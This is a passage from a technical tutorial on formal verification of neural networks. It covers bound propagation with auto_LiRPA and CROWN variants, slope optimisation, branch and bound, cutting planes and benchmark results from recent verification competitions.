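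Take a product $xy$ with $x$ in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$. Since $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ and $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)$ cannot be negative, multiplying them out gives

$$l_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_xl_y\;\le\; xy\;\le\; u_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_xu_y.$$

Transformers need this rule because their attention layers multiply two matrices that both depend on the input. Attention also uses softmax, which we can break down into exponentials, a sum and a division, each with its own rule.

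### Adding up coefficients where paths meet

During the backward pass, every node $i$ has a coefficient matrix $A_i$, and there is one running constant $d$. At each step they satisfy

$$\sum_i A_i\,h_i+d\;\le\;h_o,$$

where $h_i$ is the value of node $i$ and $h_o$ is the output. At the start, $A_o$ is the identity matrix and everything else is zero. To process a node, the algorithm replaces $A_ih_i$ by its linear lower bound, adds the resulting coefficients to those of the node's inputs, adds the constant to $d$ and sets $A_i$ to zero. No step breaks the inequality, so the final bound is sound. It contains only the graph's input nodes, because every other coefficient has become zero.

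The order matters because a node may pass its result to several others. The algorithm counts how many of those are still unprocessed and takes a node only when its count reaches zero. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, use the same kind of count in Luna, a newer implementation. A simple reverse topological order would also guarantee correct results, contrary to what they write, because by definition it puts each node after all the nodes that use its result.

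A small residual network shows the effect. Let $x$ range over [−2, 1] and let

$$p=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad r=\mathrm{ReLU}(p-0.5),\qquad m=0.25+p-r.$$

The value $p$ reaches the margin $m$ directly through the skip connection and also through $r$. Processing $m$ gives $p$ the coefficient 1 and $r$ the coefficient −1. auto_LiRPA processes $r$ next, because it must process every node that uses $p$ before $p$ itself. Since $p$ lies in [0, 1], the input to the second ReLU lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and its upper line is $r\le 0.5\,p$. Substituting this line reduces the coefficient of $p$ from 1 to 0.5. Because the coefficient is still positive, auto_LiRPA replaces $p$ with its lower line, which is zero because the input interval [−2, 1] extends further below zero than above it. The resulting bound, $m\ge 0.25$, is exact and proves robustness.

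If we had processed $p$ once for each path, the skip connection would have used the lower line, $p\ge 0$, and the other path the upper line, $p\le (x+2)/3$. At $x=1$ this gives only $m\ge -0.25$, the same as IBP. The bound would still be sound, but we would lose the cancellation between the two paths.

### Backward, forward and mixed modes

The library can also work from the input to the output. In forward mode, every neuron has a linear lower and upper bound in terms of the input, and each operation combines the bounds of its inputs. A neuron then needs a coefficient for each perturbed input value. In backward mode it needs one for each output. The approximate computing times, measured in ordinary passes through the network and ignoring constants, are:

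| Mode | Limits on hidden neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | intervals | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP | from IBP | number of outputs |
| Forward | from forward mode | number of perturbed inputs |
| Forward+backward | from forward mode | number of perturbed inputs |
| Full backward (CROWN) | from separate backward passes | number of neurons to bound |

The forward+backward row is for networks with fewer outputs than perturbed inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 input values and ten scores, so CROWN-IBP takes far less computation than forward mode. For an image generator with five inputs and thousands of output pixels, forward mode takes far less. Forward+backward is a sensible compromise when few inputs vary and the IBP bounds are too loose.

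Forward mode is usually looser than a backward pass. Xu and colleagues work through a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, where IBP and forward mode both give a lower bound of −56. A backward pass that reuses the bounds from forward mode gives −42. The difference comes entirely from one neuron, which affects the output along two paths with coefficients −3.5 and 2. The backward pass combines these into a single coefficient of −1.5 before it bounds the neuron. Forward mode bounds each path separately, so it takes the neuron at its maximum on one path and at zero on the other.

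### Memory in convolutional layers

CROWN's full coefficient matrix between two convolutional layers takes 17 GB when each layer has 64 channels of 32 by 32 values. But with a 3 by 3 kernel, each neuron depends on only 9 × 64 = 576 values in the layer below, so nearly all the entries are zero.

auto_LiRPA's remedy is called patches mode. It stores only the small block of coefficients around each neuron's position. In this example a block has 576 entries, and the total falls to about 150 MB. Going back through a second 3 by 3 convolution widens the block to 5 by 5 positions and the total to about 420 MB. The block grows by two positions per layer, so after 16 such layers it is wider than the image and there is nothing left to save. LeCates and Wu report that by default the library uses full matrices and switches to patches by a heuristic.

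Patches do not help with every memory problem. CROWN-IBP makes only one backward pass, but training also has to store the intermediate results needed for gradients. Xu and colleagues trained on batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images with four GTX 1080 Ti cards. A seven-layer convolutional network needed 20.5 GB with CROWN-IBP and 4.4 GB with ordinary training. Two larger architectures, DenseNet and WideResNet, ran out of memory without loss fusion, which bounds the loss itself instead of one margin per class.

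### Using the library

These lines bound the margins of one image:

```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from auto_LiRPA import BoundedModule, BoundedTensor
from auto_LiRPA.perturbations import PerturbationLpNorm

model.eval()
bounded = BoundedModule(model, torch.empty_like(image))
box = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=np.inf, eps=8/255)
x = BoundedTensor(image, box)
lower, upper = bounded.compute_bounds(x=(x,), C=C, method="CROWN-IBP")
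```

`BoundedModule` wraps the model by running it on an example input and recording the operations as a graph. If it has no rule for an operation, it stops with an error that lists the unsupported operation, and the user has to rewrite that part of the model or add a rule. Leaving out `model.eval()` causes no such error, but dropout and batch normalisation stay in training mode, so the wrapped model's scores differ from those of the deployed model. Comparing the two models' scores on a few images can reveal this. Code that branches on the input values is more dangerous, because the graph contains only the branch that the example took, and the bounds may be wrong for inputs that take the other one.

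The next two lines declare the perturbation. The usual mistake is to forget input normalisation. If preprocessing divides the pixel values by 0.2, a radius of 8/255 declared after this step is only 1.6/255 in pixel values, so the verifier proves a much weaker property than intended. This raises no error, but the certified accuracy looks too high. It may even exceed the accuracy under a PGD attack at the intended radius, which is impossible for a correct figure. The safest fix is to make normalisation the first layer of the model. ε is then still measured in pixel values, and the bounds are no looser because normalisation is affine.

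The `method` argument selects the bound. auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, part of the library's documentation, compares four methods on an adversarially trained network. IBP is usually very loose there, while CROWN gives a reasonably tight bound almost instantly. α-CROWN gives the tightest bounds by optimising the slopes of the lower lines, which takes a few seconds. If a method is too loose for the network, nearly every image is reported as "unknown". If it needs more memory than the graphics card has, it fails with an out-of-memory error. Smaller batches may fix this. If they don't, users can try CROWN-IBP, which needs much less memory than full CROWN. All the methods are sound, so users can run several and keep the highest lower limit for each margin.

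`C` is the specification matrix, and its three dimensions are image, margin and class. If we leave it out, the library bounds each class score separately and loses the cancellation between scores, so the certified accuracy is well below the published one. It should omit the row that compares the true class with itself, because that margin is always zero and would make a test for positive margins fail on every image.

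The result is a lower and an upper limit for each margin. The image is certified if every entry of `lower` is positive. A negative entry in `lower` is inconclusive, but a negative entry in `upper` means that the network misclassifies every input in the box. It is sensible to try a new setup on a network with known limits, such as Network A, before using it on real data.

### Word substitutions and weight changes

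The shape of the perturbation set matters only in the last step, where we minimise the linear function over the allowed inputs. The set can be a box or any other shape, as long as this minimum is easy to compute and we have valid limits for the hidden neurons.

Xu and colleagues use this for text. A classifier turns each word into a vector, called an embedding, and an attacker may replace up to δ words with synonyms from a fixed list. The linear bound is a sum with one term per word. For each word, we compute the most that any synonym can lower its term. Suppose three words contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the synonyms that lower these terms most contribute 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3. The drops are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. With δ = 2, the minimum is the original sum of 1.1 minus the two largest drops, or 0.4. They use dynamic programming for this step, which gives the same answer.

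They tested it with a Transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on SST-2, a dataset of sentences labelled positive or negative. The table gives the accuracy on unchanged text and the highest verified accuracy they report for each model. Certified training here means training with the CROWN-IBP bound against six substitutions.

| Model | Training | Unchanged text | 1 word | 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
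| LSTM | ordinary | 84.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| LSTM | certified | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer | ordinary | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| Transformer | certified | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

The 65.0% and 38.7% for the ordinary Transformer come from forward+backward mode, while IBP proved only 0.6%. The choice of bound mattered much less for certified training. Training with IBP alone reached 76.6% on the Transformer and 76.2% on the LSTM, and the LSTM's difference of 0.4 points is well within the variation between training runs. These certificates cover only the listed synonyms, not paraphrases or inserted words.

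Weights are also input nodes of the graph, so the same algorithm can bound the effect of changing them. Affine layers then multiply two varying quantities, so they need the product rule. Xu and colleagues used this to train small networks whose loss provably stays low when the weights move a short distance, a property known as a flat minimum. These networks tended to be more accurate on test data, especially with very large training batches. This fits the common hypothesis that flat minima generalise better, but Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out side effects of the training objective.

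In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) put a neural controller and the physical system it controls into one graph, repeated for each time step. The bounds then reflect how later states depend on earlier ones. The system's equations can be nonlinear functions of several variables, which LiRPA can bound only by breaking them into operations from its fixed set. Akinwande and colleagues therefore add a new type of node that encloses such a function as a whole.

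### The tools in 2026

The documentation of auto_LiRPA now lists much more than the 2020 algorithms, including optimised slopes, constraints from branch and bound, and cutting planes. The library is also the basis of α,β-CROWN, the complete verifier that won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen entries. SuperSimple, which came ninth, runs only a PGD attack and then auto_LiRPA's CROWN and α-CROWN, with no branch and bound. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, also optimises ReLU slopes in the style of α-CROWN. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

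Luna is a C++ implementation of IBP, CROWN, CROWN-IBP and α-CROWN. LeCates and Wu wrote it because a Python library is awkward to call from verifiers written in other languages. Luna supports 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks from the 2025 competition, and they compared it with auto_LiRPA on those 11. On an A100 graphics card, both tools finished every case, and Luna was between 1.5 and 3.8 times as fast. The two tools' output bounds mostly had average widths within 2% of each other, though Luna's were 10% narrower on one benchmark.

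Much of the speed difference is probably start-up time. On tiny networks auto_LiRPA took 4.8 seconds and Luna took 0.5, and their CPU-only times on several small benchmarks are close to these. A user who bounds thousands of images in one session would start the library only once. Luna's gain on the CIFAR-100 residual networks looks more substantial, at 13 seconds per case instead of 25. But Luna does not yet support softmax or products of two varying inputs, so it can't handle standard Transformers.

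### Which networks are within reach

The largest network for which Ladner and colleagues give a size is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its 18 properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Tools could attempt these properties in the competition, but their inclusion doesn't show that any tool proved them. LeCates and Wu obtained bounds for every network in their comparison. The largest, with 67 million parameters, belongs to a group of networks that have only two inputs and mostly zero weights. Their largest image classifier had 7.4 million parameters, and their CIFAR-100 residual networks had up to 3.8 million.

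The Transformers are much smaller. The competition's vision Transformer benchmark has two models for CIFAR-10, with two and three layers, three attention heads and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, made the models shallow and narrow because Transformers are hard to verify. It also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that changes with the input, with batch normalisation, which is affine after training. The perturbation radius is only 1/255, and the clean accuracies are about 60% and 62%. Other benchmarks use vision Transformers in image generators, where only four or five inputs vary.

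In safeNLP, a language benchmark from the competition, a large, separate encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the tools verify only a classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. The input box encloses the vectors of a set of generated paraphrases. The proof therefore does not cover the encoder or any paraphrase whose vector falls outside the box.

Memory use and loose bounds both make it hard to apply CROWN to larger networks. VGG-16's first two convolutional layers have 3.2 million neurons each, and a full coefficient matrix between them would take about 41 TB. Patches would reduce this to about 7 GB, but they grow as CROWN propagates further back, and full CROWN needs such coefficients for every layer. More memory does not tighten the bounds. The lower plane for a product can be too low by as much as the width of one interval times the width of the other, so doubling both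 widths quadruples the largest possible error. A Transformer has such products in every layer, and the bounds from one layer determine the interval widths in the next.

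## Tightening a bound that fails to certify

When CROWN returns a negative bound, it makes sense to run a PGD attack first, because it takes seconds and a single violating input disproves the property. If the attack finds nothing, the user can try to tighten the bound. Adjusting the slopes of the lower lines takes the least computation. Splitting neurons into cases takes far more, but with enough time it will prove or disprove the property for any ReLU network.

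### Adjusting the slopes

CROWN picks each lower slope by comparing areas at a single neuron, and two choices that are sensible separately can be bad together. Network B shows how. It has one input $x$ in [−1, 2] and computes

$$f=\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

This is $|x|/2$, so the exact minimum is 0. The first neuron has limits [−1, 2] and gets slope 1, and the second has limits [−2, 1] and gets slope 0. CROWN's bound is therefore $f\ge\tfrac12x$, which falls to −0.5 at $x=-1$. IBP gives the exact answer, 0, because neither ReLU can output a negative number.

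With slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ the bound becomes

$$f\ge\tfrac12(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,x,$$

and any two equal slopes make $x$ cancel and give 0.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, find such slopes by gradient ascent, a method now called α-CROWN. (Kaidi Xu is the first author of both this paper and the auto_LiRPA paper.) Since the final bound is sound for any slopes between 0 and 1, we can search for the setting that makes it highest:

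$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\;\min_{x\in S}\;\big(g(\alpha)\,x+c(\alpha)\big).$$

The inner minimum has the closed form from the CROWN section. Automatic differentiation supplies the derivative of the result with respect to each slope. The algorithm takes a step uphill, moves any slope that has left [0, 1] back to the nearest end, and repeats. (The corresponding formula in the paper has a minimum over the slopes where it needs a maximum.)

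In Network B the worst input is initially $x=-1$, so the bound's derivative is −½ with respect to $\alpha_1$ and +½ with respect to $\alpha_2$. With a step size of 0.5, the slopes move from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25), and the bound rises from −0.5 to −0.25. The next step moves the slopes to (0.5, 0.5), where the bound equals the exact minimum. Other step sizes can overshoot, so it is best to keep the highest bound found. The search can stop as soon as the bound is positive, because the bound is sound even before the search converges.

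In a deeper network, the slopes affect both the final backward pass and the earlier passes that compute pre-activation bounds for the hidden neurons. Better slopes in early layers therefore also tighten the relaxation in later ones. This is how α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program, even though the program optimises over the whole triangle at each neuron. The linear program has to treat the pre-activation bounds as fixed, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. In an example from Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN soon gave a tighter bound than a linear program that used ordinary CROWN's pre-activation bounds. A linear program that used the optimised pre-activation bounds was slightly tighter still.

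Each hidden neuron can have its own set of slopes for computing its limits. With $L$ layers of $d$ neurons, this requires on the order of $L^2d^2$ variables, or about 50 million for seven layers of 1,024 neurons. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shares one set among all the neurons of a layer, which reduces the number to the order of $L^2d$, or about 50,000 in the same example.

The optimization is slow because every step repeats the bound computation and adds a gradient pass. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) reports timings on four CPU cores for 100 MNIST images and a sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons. The initial lines certified 27 images in 16 seconds. With 20 steps for each output bound, the method certified 33 images, and the whole run took 53 minutes. Six more images is a small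 gain for about 200 times the running time, although a graphics card would make the run much faster.

### The single-neuron barrier

Network A's margin bound uses only upper lines, which have no free slope, so α-CROWN gives the same $m\ge-0.5$ as full CROWN.

Solving the linear program doesn't help either. At the input (1, 0), both first-layer pre-activations are 1 and both ReLUs output 1, but the triangle for limits [−2, 2] allows any output up to 1.5. If both outputs are 1.5, then $h_1+h_2-1$ equals 2 and $h_3$ can be 2, which gives a margin of −0.5.

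The value 1.5 is the weighted average of the ReLU's outputs at $z=2$ (weight ¾) and $z=-2$ (weight ¼). Either neuron could have that average over some collection of inputs, but both cannot have it over the same collection, because $x_1+x_2=2$ only at the corner (1, 1), where $x_1-x_2$ is 0. A relaxation that treats neurons one at a time cannot express this restriction.

This is the convex relaxation barrier that Salman and colleagues described in 2019. No convex region smaller than the triangle contains the ReLU's graph, so any convex method that relaxes each neuron separately must allow everything the linear program allows. If the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, the best possible slopes give exactly the linear program's optimum. Tighter pre-activation bounds can improve that optimum, but computing them with the same relaxation is subject to the same barrier one layer earlier. Overcoming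 the barrier requires splitting neurons into cases or adding constraints that involve several neurons at once.

### Splitting neurons into cases

Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron and treats $z_j\ge0$ and $z_j<0$ as separate cases. The neuron is stable in both, so it needs no relaxation. The verifier computes a bound for each case and splits again wherever the bound is still negative. The lowest bound among all the cases is sound for the whole box, so a user can stop the search at any time and still have a valid bound.

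In Network A, split the first neuron. If $x_1+x_2<0$, then $h_1=0$ and $h_2\le2$, so $h_3$ is at most 1 and $m\ge0.5$. That case is finished. If $x_1+x_2\ge0$, then $h_1=x_1+x_2$ exactly, but $h_2$ still has its upper line, and

$$h_1+h_2\le(x_1+x_2)+0.5\,(x_1-x_2+2)=1.5\,x_1+0.5\,x_2+1.$$

At (1, 1) this is 3, as before, and the bound stays at −0.5, so we also have to split the second neuron. Both first-layer neurons are then exact, so the sum is at most 2, as in the earlier case analysis. This gives $m\ge0.5$ in both new cases and completes the proof that the network is robust, with three final cases in total.

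So far the calculation has used each neuron's new state but not the condition that defines the case. CROWN still minimises over the full box, including inputs that belong to the other case. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, brings the condition in through a split multiplier β. Suppose we want the minimum of $x$ over [−1, 1] given that $x\ge0$. The answer is 0, but minimising over the box gives −1. For any $\beta\ge0$, subtracting $\beta x$ can only lower the expression where $x\ge0$, so

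$$x\;\ge\;x-\beta x=(1-\beta)\,x\;\ge\;-|1-\beta|.$$

This is valid for every β, and β = 1 gives the exact answer.

In a network, the backward pass does the same to the coefficient $a_j$ of each split neuron just after passing its ReLU:

$$a_j\leftarrow\begin{cases}a_j-\beta_j&\text{if the case assumes } z_j\ge0,\\ a_j+\beta_j&\text{if the case assumes } z_j<0.\end{cases}$$

The rest of CROWN stays the same. Setting every multiplier to 0 gives the ordinary bound. Gradient ascent adjusts the multipliers and the slopes together.

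Network A has a use for the multipliers too. Where both first-layer neurons are active, the third pre-activation is $2x_1-1$, and over the full box its lower limit is −3. The two conditions imply $x_1\ge0$. With both multipliers at 1, the expression becomes

$$2x_1-(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)-1=-1,$$

so the lower limit rises to −1. This doesn't change the margin here, but in a deeper network a narrower range tightens the lines further on. A condition may also add nothing. Wang and colleagues introduce the method with the inputs $x$ and $y$ in [−1, 1], the quantity $x+y$ and the condition $x-y\ge0$. In fact $x+y$ still ranges over all of [−2, 2], because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy the condition.

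The multipliers also make the search complete. A deep search can produce cases that contain no inputs, for example $x<0$ together with $x-0.5\ge0$. Once every neuron is split, CROWN bounds a linear function over the whole box, and that bound may be negative with nothing left to split. Xu and colleagues proved that plain LiRPA inside branch and bound is therefore incomplete, and they used a linear programming solver for the cases it could not resolve. β-CROWN does not need the solver. Giving both conditions in the example the same multiplier β adds $\beta x-\beta(x-0.5)=0.5\beta$ to the bound, which grows without limit as β increases, so the bound eventually becomes positive and the empty case closes. If the pre-activation bounds are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the optimum of the linear program with the split conditions.

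### How much splitting gains

Branch and bound for neural networks used to rely on linear programming (LP) solvers, which are hard to run in parallel. Xu and colleagues built a verifier that uses looser bounds, which a graphics card can compute for hundreds of cases at once, and tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep. On the hardest properties for Base, the older LP-based verifier BaBSR examined 1,843 cases on average and failed to finish within an hour on 35.2% of the properties. The new verifier had to examine about 50 times as many cases (96,755) because its bounds were looser, but it took less than a quarter of the time and failed on 13.0% of the properties.

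Wang and colleagues compared methods on 100 properties for each of the same three networks. The table gives the mean time in seconds, followed by the share of properties unsolved after an hour. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing the next neuron.

| Bound for each case | Rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | BaBSR | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| α-CROWN with LP fallback | BaBSR | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
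| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

The figures for the older methods come from the papers that introduced them, so different hardware probably explains part of the improvement. Solving times also vary widely around the means. If an unsolved property counts as a full hour, the 3% in the bottom row account for about 108 seconds of Base's 118-second mean, and the other properties averaged about ten seconds. β-CROWN solved more than 90% of the properties within ten seconds. A user with limited compute time can therefore start with a short time limit, which is enough for most of what the tool can prove, and then decide whether to spend hours on the remaining cases.

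### Choosing which neuron to split

Each split can double the number of cases, so a poor choice adds a lot of computation. BaBSR uses quantities it already has to estimate how much each split would raise the bound, and splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes a few of BaBSR's best candidates, bounds the cases that each split would create, and chooses the split that improves the bound most. In the table above, this extra work nearly halves the mean time on Base.

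Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, propose a rule called DRG that looks at the point where the proof fails. CROWN's final bound is a linear function, and its minimum over the box is at a known corner $x^*$. If the real network also violates the property at $x^*$, the search is over. Otherwise the relaxation must be too loose there. DRG gives each neuron with a negative coefficient the score

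$$|a_j|\times\big(\text{upper line at } z_j(x^*)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j(x^*))\big).$$

Neurons with positive coefficients score zero because the bound uses their lower line, whose slope α-CROWN can already adjust, while only a split can improve the upper line.

In Network A, full CROWN's bound is $m\ge\tfrac16-\tfrac23x_1$. This bound is lowest at $x_1=1$, and the rule sets $x_2=-1$ because $x_2$ has a coefficient of zero. At (1, −1), the first neuron's pre-activation is 0, where the upper line gives 1 and the ReLU gives 0, so the neuron scores ⅔ × 1 = ⅔. The second neuron's pre-activation is 2, where the upper line equals the ReLU, so it scores 0. The third neuron scores ⅓. DRG therefore splits the first neuron, as we did above, then splits the second in the case that remains open.

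Li and colleagues give an example in which the neuron with the wider range is the worse one to split. One neuron ranges over [−2, 18] and another over [−4, 4], with equal weights. At the failing point, their pre-activations are 8 and 0. The wide neuron's upper line is too high there by 1 and the narrow neuron's by 2, so splitting the narrow one removes more of the error.

DRG's measured gains are mixed. On the Deep network, it reduced the mean number of branches from BaBSR's 1,699 to 8, but the medians were 1 and 0, so a few difficult properties account for nearly all of the difference. The mean time fell from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds. On Wide, the means rose from 33,533 to 52,884 branches and from 25 to 31 seconds. On Base, DRG took 29 seconds and BaBSR took 41. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks tested and had the lowest mean time on three of them. The argument for ignoring lower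 lines has better support. When Li and colleagues also counted the gap under the lower line, the mean number of branches rose from DRG's 578 to 43,855 on the Base properties that both versions solved.

### Constraints on several neurons

The other way past the barrier is to tell the relaxation how neurons depend on each other. In Network A, every input in the box satisfies

$$h_1+h_2\le x_1+1.$$

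The left side is $2x_1$, $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ or 0, depending on which neurons are active, and none of these exceeds $x_1+1$ inside the box. The separate triangles only imply $h_1+h_2\le x_1+2$. A constraint like $h_1+h_2\le x_1+1$ is called a cutting plane, or cut, because it removes points that the relaxation allows but the network never reaches.

A cut enters the backward pass through a multiplier, just as a split does. With the third neuron's limits at [−1, 2], we had $m\ge1.5-\tfrac23(h_1+h_2)$. The expression $h_1+h_2-x_1-1$ is never positive, so we can add ⅔ of it without making the bound unsound:

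$$m\ge1.5-\tfrac23(h_1+h_2)+\tfrac23(h_1+h_2-x_1-1)=\tfrac56-\tfrac23x_1\ge\tfrac16.$$

This proves robustness without splitting. Also using the cut to compute the third neuron's limits narrows them to [−1, 1] and raises the margin bound to 0.5, which is exact.

Finding good cuts is the hard part. We found ours by checking the cases by hand, which is the work that cuts are meant to avoid in a large network. PRIMA, one of several verifiers that relax small groups of neurons jointly, computes such constraints for each group. Wang and colleagues compared PRIMA with β-CROWN and SDP-FO on adversarially trained networks. SDP-FO uses semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices and gives a tighter but much slower relaxation. The table shows certified accuracy in percent over 200 test images, with radius 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

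| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN with splits | Survives PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 32.8 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 65.0 |

On the MNIST network, β-CROWN took 21 seconds per image, PRIMA 136 seconds and SDP-FO more than 20 hours. Splitting gained more than joint relaxation there and took less time, although PRIMA was faster than β-CROWN on the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Mix. With the same weights, the MNIST network's verified accuracy is 1% or 70.5%, depending on the verifier.

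Cuts and splits can be used together. GCP-CROWN, from 2022, extends β-CROWN so that its backward pass accepts arbitrary linear constraints on the network's neurons, each with its own multiplier. It takes these constraints from a mixed-integer programming solver, which routinely generates cuts. BICCOS, from 2024, derives them from the verifier's own search. Suppose the verifier has verified the case where neuron 5 is active and neuron 9 is inactive. Any remaining violation must then have neuron 5 inactive or neuron 9 active. With a 0/1 variable for each neuron's state, this condition becomes a linear constraint that holds in every other branch. If the proof still works without one of the two assumptions, the verifier can drop that assumption to get a shorter constraint that excludes more cases.

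How much cuts help depends on the problem. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested BICCOS and β-CROWN on 14 networks under ℓ2 perturbations, with 150 seconds per image. BICCOS certified at most 1.5 percentage points more images than β-CROWN, and the same number on six networks. They left out GCP-CROWN because its cut generation does not produce proper cuts for ℓ2 perturbations. The conditions were unfavourable for cuts because the radii were large and α-CROWN alone certified almost nothing on many of the networks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much cuts help on the usual ℓ∞ boxes.

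### Clipping the input box

A failed proof still narrows down where a violation could be. Full CROWN's bound on Network A, $m\ge\tfrac16-\tfrac23x_1$, is positive whenever $x_1<0.25$, so that part of the box is already certified. We can discard it and run CROWN again with $x_1$ in [0.25, 1]. Both first-layer neurons now range over [−0.75, 2] instead of [−2, 2], so their upper lines lie closer to the ReLU. The new bound is $m\ge-0.046$.

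This still fails, but the new linear bound is positive for all $x_1$ up to about 0.958. A third CROWN run on only $x_1\in[0.95,1]$ gives $m\ge0.45$. Together the three runs cover the whole box and prove the network robust without splits or cuts.

This idea is called domain clipping, and Clip-and-Verify (2025) applies it inside branch and bound. Once CROWN has bounded the split neurons in terms of the input, the conditions that define a case also become linear constraints on the input, so they can remove inputs that belong to other cases. The same constraints can tighten the pre-activation bounds of hidden neurons without first shrinking the input box.

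Clipping will usually help less than it does on Network A, whose bound depends on only one input. A linear constraint shortens an input's interval only if some values in that interval violate the constraint whatever values the other inputs take. This rarely happens with 3,072 inputs, so shrinking the input box should work best when few inputs vary. For images, using the constraint to tighten the hidden neurons' bounds directly is more promising.

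### Beyond ReLU

A ReLU becomes linear after one split, but a sigmoid or GELU does not. *Neural network verification with branch-and-bound for general nonlinearities* (Shi et al., 2025) extends the search to such functions by splitting a neuron's range at a chosen point and relaxing each part separately. It also covers operations with several inputs, such as the product $xy$, where halving the range of $x$ halves the largest possible error of the lower plane. The bounds approach the exact values as the pieces shrink, but no finite number of splits makes the problem linear, so the search may never finish if the smallest margin is exactly zero.

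Optimising the lines is also harder without ReLU. Kern and colleagues point out that α-CROWN needs hand-written formulas for each activation function, or else has to break the function into simpler operations. Their method, SLiR, starts from any slope $s$ and shifts the line up until it clears the curve:

$$\sigma(z)\le s\,z+\max_{l\le t\le u}\big(\sigma(t)-s\,t\big).$$

Every slope then gives a valid line, so gradient ascent can adjust both the upper and lower lines. For some functions, such as the sigmoid, the maximum has a closed form. For others, SLiR first encloses the curve between piecewise linear functions, which it does only once, and computes the maximum from those. SLiR's implementation needs 154 lines of code for the activation functions that both tools support, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

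The table gives the number of images certified out of 100 after optimisation, at radius 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. The PGD columns give the number for which an attack found no violation.

| Activation | MNIST: α-CROWN | SLiR | PGD | CIFAR-10: α-CROWN | SLiR | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 70 | 75 | 92 | 14 | 21 | 60 |
| Swish | 47 | 76 | 86 | 5 | 23 | 61 |
| Mish | 6 | 66 | 92 | 1 | 20 | 60 |
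| LiSHT | 9 | 86 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

The gain is small for GELU, for which α-CROWN has a dedicated relaxation, and large for Mish, which α-CROWN breaks into many elementary functions. For the sigmoid, both methods certified 33 images. Kern and colleagues report up to 7.8 times as many verified properties, a figure that appears to compare the 86 images SLiR certified for LiSHT with the 11 certified by an earlier method based on precomputed relaxations. SLiR does much worse on CIFAR-10, where for LiSHT it certifies none of the 56 images that survive PGD.

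Verifiers for control systems also have to split more than ReLUs. CLIPPER, a verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, splits both the controller's neurons and the physical state at any time step. Previously, input splitting could divide only the initial state. With 96 subcases allowed, splitting later states as well made the final set of possible states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two benchmarks. On 12 problems from a 2025 competition, CLIPPER certified six of the eight whose specifications hold and computed the reachable states for the four whose specifications fail. CORA, the best of the other tools, produced results for eight of the 12, was faster than CLIPPER on three of these, and gave the tightest final set on six. No tool solved the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking problem.

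### ℓ2 perturbations

Under the ℓ2 norm the allowed inputs form a ball, but CROWN relaxes each neuron over an interval, and together the intervals describe a box. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in $n$ dimensions are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 32 times as far with 1,000 neurons. CROWN's lines have to remain valid at all the extra points in the box, which makes them looser.

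SDP-CROWN, from 2025, adds an ellipsoid around the pre-activation values at each layer, so its linear bounds only need to hold where the box and the ellipsoid overlap. The ellipsoid's axes align with the neurons' coordinates. Weight matrices usually tilt it, and enclosing the tilted ellipsoid in an axis-aligned one can add a lot of empty space. This error is small for networks trained with Lipschitz regularisation, which keeps their sensitivity to inputs low, but not for most other networks.

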